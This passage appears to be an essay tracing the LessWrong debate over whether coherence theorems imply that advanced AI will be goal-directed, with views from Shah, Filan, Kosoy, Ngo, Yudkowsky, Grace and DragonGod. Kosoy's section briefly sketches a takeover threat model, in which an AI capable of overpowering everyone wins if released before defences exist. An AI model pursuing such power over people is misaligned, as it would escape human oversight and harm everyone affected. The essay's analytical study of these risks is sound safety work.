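Nearly everyone who later revisited Shah's post accepted its central claim. They disagreed about whether anyone had seriously believed the opposite, and about what to expect of advanced AI if the theorems don't settle whether it will be goal-directed.

### The reviews of Shah's post

In the winter of 2019–20, LessWrong readers reviewed posts for a "Best of 2018" collection, and Shah's was a candidate. One reader found the post very surprising and asked for a review by someone who held the view Shah was attacking. Daniel Filan nearly fit that description. He worked with Shah at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but counted himself among the people who "freak out about goal-directedness".

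Filan thought that the post was "strictly speaking" true and that its opening section proved it. He objected only to the title, because he took coherence arguments to include the idea that nobody can be willing to give away unlimited money. He wanted the post in the collection partly because it might provoke people who shared his worries. He believed they had good answers to most of the questions it raised, but he couldn't name a compelling one offhand. He also found Fernandez's new definition of goal-directedness unconvincing and thought a better one would leave him much less confused.

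Filan had listed some of those questions with his own guesses at the answers. He later couldn't remember why he had answered one of them "low" and wondered if he had meant "high". Someone replied that the phrase "random utility-maximizer" was ambiguous, and that "low" was right if one draws evenly from all utility functions over histories of actions and observations. That person then noticed that they had told him roughly the same thing three years earlier. Turner's results for the lamp robot also depend on how one draws the utility functions.

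Vanessa Kosoy had "mixed feelings". She agreed that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, and thought it important to correct anyone who believed they did. But she didn't think Yudkowsky was one of them. As she read him, he assumed an agent was goal-directed and argued that it must then be an expected-utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents.

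She added that even the claim she attributed to Yudkowsky "doesn't buy us much", for the reason Shah had given. Her own model of how an agent should learn in a complicated environment didn't look like expected-utility maximization. One could force it into that form, but that would leave some of the agent's behaviour undetermined. She concluded that the assumptions of the VNM theorem aren't good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour and that researchers should look for better ones. She thought this was the right lesson from Shah's observation, rather than avoiding goal-directed AI, partly because a system could develop goals without being designed to have them.

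### Where Shah and Kosoy still differed

As their exchange under the review continued past the argument over Google Maps, both positions became more exact. Kosoy distinguished strong goal-directedness from a weaker kind, such as that of an agent that makes long-term plans in the physical world but has neither fixed preferences nor consistent beliefs over time. She expected safe AI to be goal-directed only in the weaker sense, because the same is true of the people it serves. She still wanted researchers to study the strong kind because it is the simpler case, and wrote that skipping it would be like trying to understand molecules without understanding atoms.

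She also distinguished systems that have everything they need to plan from systems that learn to plan by imitating people. She thought the imitators would always be less competitive. How much this matters depends, in her account, on how capable an AI must be before it can overpower everyone else:

- If it can do so before it can imitate a person's thinking even briefly, her own preferred design is in trouble too.
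- If it needs to imitate people briefly but not for long stretches at high speed, her design has time to work and the imitators don't.
- If it needs to imitate people for long stretches, faster than they think, then imitators could safely take over the rest of the research. Even then, she thought a goal-directed AI with bad aims would probably win if someone released it before a defence was ready.

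Shah agreed that people will want AI that finds actions with good long-term consequences, but didn't think the AI had to carry out those actions itself. He doubted that anyone would discover a single true algorithm for planning. Kosoy guessed that a fairly simple one exists and would take about 20 pages to describe, drawing on known algorithms for other problems.

Shah also reviewed his own post. He still agreed with it and was "somewhat sad" that it still seemed important. He had expected the point to be obvious once somebody made it, but he didn't think the community believed it yet. His forecast had changed, however, as deep reinforcement learning came to look more promising to him. He thought this route to general intelligence was likely, "though not beyond reasonable doubt", to produce strongly goal-directed systems. Kosoy's expectations didn't depend on whether deep reinforcement learning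 succeeded.

In the 2021 discussion that ended with Shah and Grace largely agreeing, Shah said that his argument alone shouldn't greatly change anyone's probability that we will build goal-directed systems. Somebody who reasoned "VNM theorem, therefore 99%" ought to become less confident, but he doubted that people were reasoning that way. This is slightly at odds with his memory of often hearing people deduce goals from intelligence. Perhaps they repeated the deduction without basing much of their confidence on it.

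### Ngo and Yudkowsky on what expected utility predicts

In February 2019, Ngo examined the meaning of coherence in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* and concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had made it look. By 2021 his objection had become more general, and he told Shimi that "utility functions are a bad abstraction for reasoning about AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of things people can.

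Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the question in the second of the written conversations they published in late 2021. When Ngo asked what a human's utility function is defined over, Yudkowsky didn't give a definition. He thought one would have to do a few dozen exercises to acquire his concept of utility. In each, one would take an agent, perhaps a person, whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, and work out how to pump money from it or offer it money that it would turn down.

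He did describe the lesson he expected people to learn, which was that an agent loses money unless it gives possible futures numerical weights that determine how much it spends preparing for each. Suppose a farmer has one free day to prepare for either a flood, with a 10 per cent chance of doing 500 units of damage, or a drought, with a 40 per cent chance of doing 100. The expected damage is 50 units from the flood and 40 from the drought, so if the preparations work equally well, the day is better spent on the flood. A farmer who prepares for the flood acts on that comparison, even without doing the calculation.

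Ngo offered a harder case, an agent whose sense of honour leads it to pass up money. Yudkowsky answered that an observer may be able to see the concept of honour as helping the agent steer through time to a destination. Ngo objected that people often don't experience their principles this way, and gave the instinct not to kill as an example. Yudkowsky called this "a defect of human reflectivity" and held that people steer towards outcomes even when they can't see how their behaviour does so.

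This answer doesn't resolve Shah's objection. If a principle that costs an agent money can count as a means to some goal, an observer needs a rule for when it doesn't, or every agent will count as having a goal. Yudkowsky's test was whether someone can extract money from the agent, but this again assumes that the agent wants money.

Ngo then asked for evidence in the form of successful predictions made with expected utility theory, for instance in economics. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Natural selection had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and they went to the moon. He thought this was possible because the coherence in the human brain "is simple", and simple patterns carry over to situations very unlike the ones that produced them. Ngo thought that people pursue goals in new surroundings only because they can reflect on what they are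 doing, or because the surroundings are similar enough to the old ones.

Pressed again, Yudkowsky predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on possible courses of events, and will usually divide limited resources among conflicting plans by roughly multiplying the two kinds of weight. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky said that the theory makes plenty of these, but they look like common sense. For example, it predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone whom a regulation stops from making money will look for a way round it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that humans enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, even though creatures might have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills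 instead.

Ngo accepted that fitting existing data is some evidence for a theory, but he thought people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits that data, and that testing new predictions is nearly the only reliable protection against this. He argued that evolutionary theory and probability theory had both produced many surprising predictions, so expected utility theory should have done so too if it was as deep as Yudkowsky believed. "I'm currently pretty uncertain if expected utility theory is a deep or shallow theory," he said.

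Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimization to learn from. Ngo thought this made it worse that the theory had no new successful predictions about either. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but that a person lost in a forest still has to guess which way is north. He claimed less certainty than he would have in rejecting a perpetual-motion machine. When Ngo asked how likely it was that some unexpected development would save humanity, Yudkowsky said less than 10 per cent, mainly because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

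Ngo said he and Yudkowsky agreed that a large amount of consequentialism is very dangerous in an AI, but he doubted that this idea alone would tell us enough about the period before such systems exist. As an example, he cited Yudkowsky's earlier focus on AI that improves itself. Researchers had instead made rapid progress by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that his argument about self-improvement was still true and that something else had just happened earlier. Ngo thought that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will get in the way, and that if this premise is false, the forecast fails even if the theory behind it is sound.

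Nate Soares, the moderator, suspected that Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about which conclusions different kinds of observations support. That seems right, since the coherence theorems hardly came up. Yudkowsky based his confidence on a pattern he saw in people and evolution, and Ngo wanted that pattern tested before relying on it for machines.

### How much of the force Grace still credited

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, still counted the pressure that AI Impacts had described the year before as one of three reasons to expect goal-directed AI, alongside economic value and the possibility that training produces goals by accident. She called the idea that coherence arguments imply a force towards utility maximization "broadly right". But her essay lists gaps in the case for catastrophe, some of which she thought people could probably fill, and several are in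 this part of the case.

One is that reform might not make preferences more coherent. Suppose a creature prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value of oranges to match that of pears. Now it prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular. Before the change, a trader could lead it from a banana to an apple, a pear, an orange and back to a banana, collecting three payments. After the change, the same trades also yield three payments, though at different steps. Grace guessed that such repairs are rarer than ones that help, but said she didn't know.

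She also argued that some useful machines would be under no pressure to become more coherent. No physical system can fully maximize expected utility, because the calculation is too hard, so she used the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without fully maximizing. Humans are pseudo-agents, though close enough to maximizers to alarm her. As an example of a weak pseudo-agent, she imagined a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", which together keep a house tidy. It wouldn't look for new ways to tidy the house, and it would never become more coherent unless some reflex led it to think about changing itself.

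A robot like this is more relevant to a forecast than Shah's twitching one, because people might buy it. Grace doubted that the market would favour the most goal-directed designs. If maximizers tend to cause harm whenever their aims are slightly wrong, their users will suffer smaller versions of that harm and may prefer less single-minded systems. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She still expected the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the users.

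Grace also worried about how quickly a given system becomes more coherent and how much coherence it takes to cause a disaster. Both are empirical questions, and until someone investigates them, a qualitative description of the force is little help in predicting whether a disaster will happen by a particular date. She therefore was less sure in 2022 than in 2021 that the force would lead an agent to the outcome she had first described, though she still believed the force existed.

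### Doubts about "strong coherence"

Some later critics thought the debate had concentrated on the wrong kind of mind. In 2023 the LessWrong writer DragonGod used "strong coherence" to mean having goals that never change, so that a system's choices come close to maximizing a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argued that humans and other animals lack strong coherence and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce it. For example, fear, play and friendship helped mammals to reproduce, but mammals value them for their own sake, and to different degrees in different situations.

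DragonGod preferred shard theory, an account associated with Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. It treats values as influences on decisions. Particular situations activate these values, and reinforcement strengthens or weakens them. Such an agent may well avoid dominated strategies, but it would do so by adjusting its many values, without replacing them with one utility function. DragonGod labelled all this low-confidence speculation and asked for experiments to test whether systems become more coherent as training continues.

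Several readers thought that a capable enough system would sort out its own jumble of influences. One imagined it deciding to refine them into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. DragonGod replied that this assumed the conclusion, and said they would refuse a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximizer.

A better reply was that an agent can leave its own values alone and still build a maximizer, as humans may be doing. DragonGod objected that nobody knows how to design a competent maximizer, since we can produce sophisticated minds only through search processes such as training or evolution. The other participant thought that this might change within five years, and that one can always wrap a mind in a procedure that generates plans and picks the highest-scoring one. DragonGod's evidence from animals doesn't bear on whether an agent could build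 a maximizer, because no animal before us could build a mind on purpose.

### What later readers thought Yudkowsky had meant

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay critical of Yudkowsky, originally included his use of coherence arguments among its cases. After Shah and another reader commented, its writer saw a more favourable way to interpret that use, and said they would now add caveats to the case or leave it out.

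When another writer attributed to Yudkowsky the view that advanced AI will care only about how the future turns out, a commenter replied with passages from his essay on coherent decisions. In one, on the Allais paradox, Yudkowsky says it is not "mathematically improper" to value the comfortable feeling of certainty one has while deciding, though he doubts that this feeling should outweigh millions of dollars or human lives. So in the essay he allows preferences that aren't about final outcomes.

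A second commenter thought that Yudkowsky had always meant utility over entire histories of the universe, the opposite of what Ngo had inferred from the circular taxi ride. The commenter added that coherence arguments show only that an agent will behave as if it had a utility function, and hadn't seen anyone explain well the further step to concluding that it will think like a maximizer. Ngo removed the claim about Yudkowsky's views, but guessed that Yudkowsky would answer any direct question about empty utility functions correctly without having worked the answer into the rest of his thinking.

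Yudkowsky was the critic who reopened the discussion under Shah's post in 2026 with the argument about training, though he also asked whether he was missing something.

Others in that discussion judged the post separately from its title. One said the title was false and had "led many people astray", but thought the post made "a fine locally valid point" if readers ignored the title. Another had found the post's distinction between snapshots and histories useful several times. Shah's defender thought the title was good as written.

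### The positions side by side

The table summarizes each participant's latest stated view. Filan and Kosoy wrote their reviews in the winter of 2019–20 and may have changed their minds since.

| Participant | Does coherence entail goals? | Does it make them likelier? | What else does the argument need? | Are goal-directed systems expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | No | It can strengthen goals an agent already has, by an unknown amount | A reason why the AI would care about anything, such as how people build it | Yes, probably |
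| Filan | No, on the strict reading | Somewhat, if coherence rules out giving away unlimited money | A better definition of goal-directedness | He worries about them |
| Kosoy | No | It describes agents that already have goals | Better mathematical assumptions than those of the VNM theorem | Yes, and safety may require them |
| Ngo | No | Nobody can say until someone explains what maximizing means for a real agent | An account of goals in terms of concepts and desires, and tested predictions | Yes, but other factors may matter more before they arrive |
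| Grace | No | Yes, for systems with some goals already | Evidence that the pressure is strong enough to matter | Plausibly, though weaker designs may be more popular |
| Yudkowsky | Only together with a process that rewards outcomes | Yes | Training or selection that judges later results | Yes, by default |
| DragonGod | No | Not in the form of a single fixed utility function | Evidence that training makes systems more coherent | Not in the strong sense |
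| Shah's defender in 2026 | No | Only if outcomes already matter to the agent | A reason to think they will, such as current training methods | Yes, as a very strong default |
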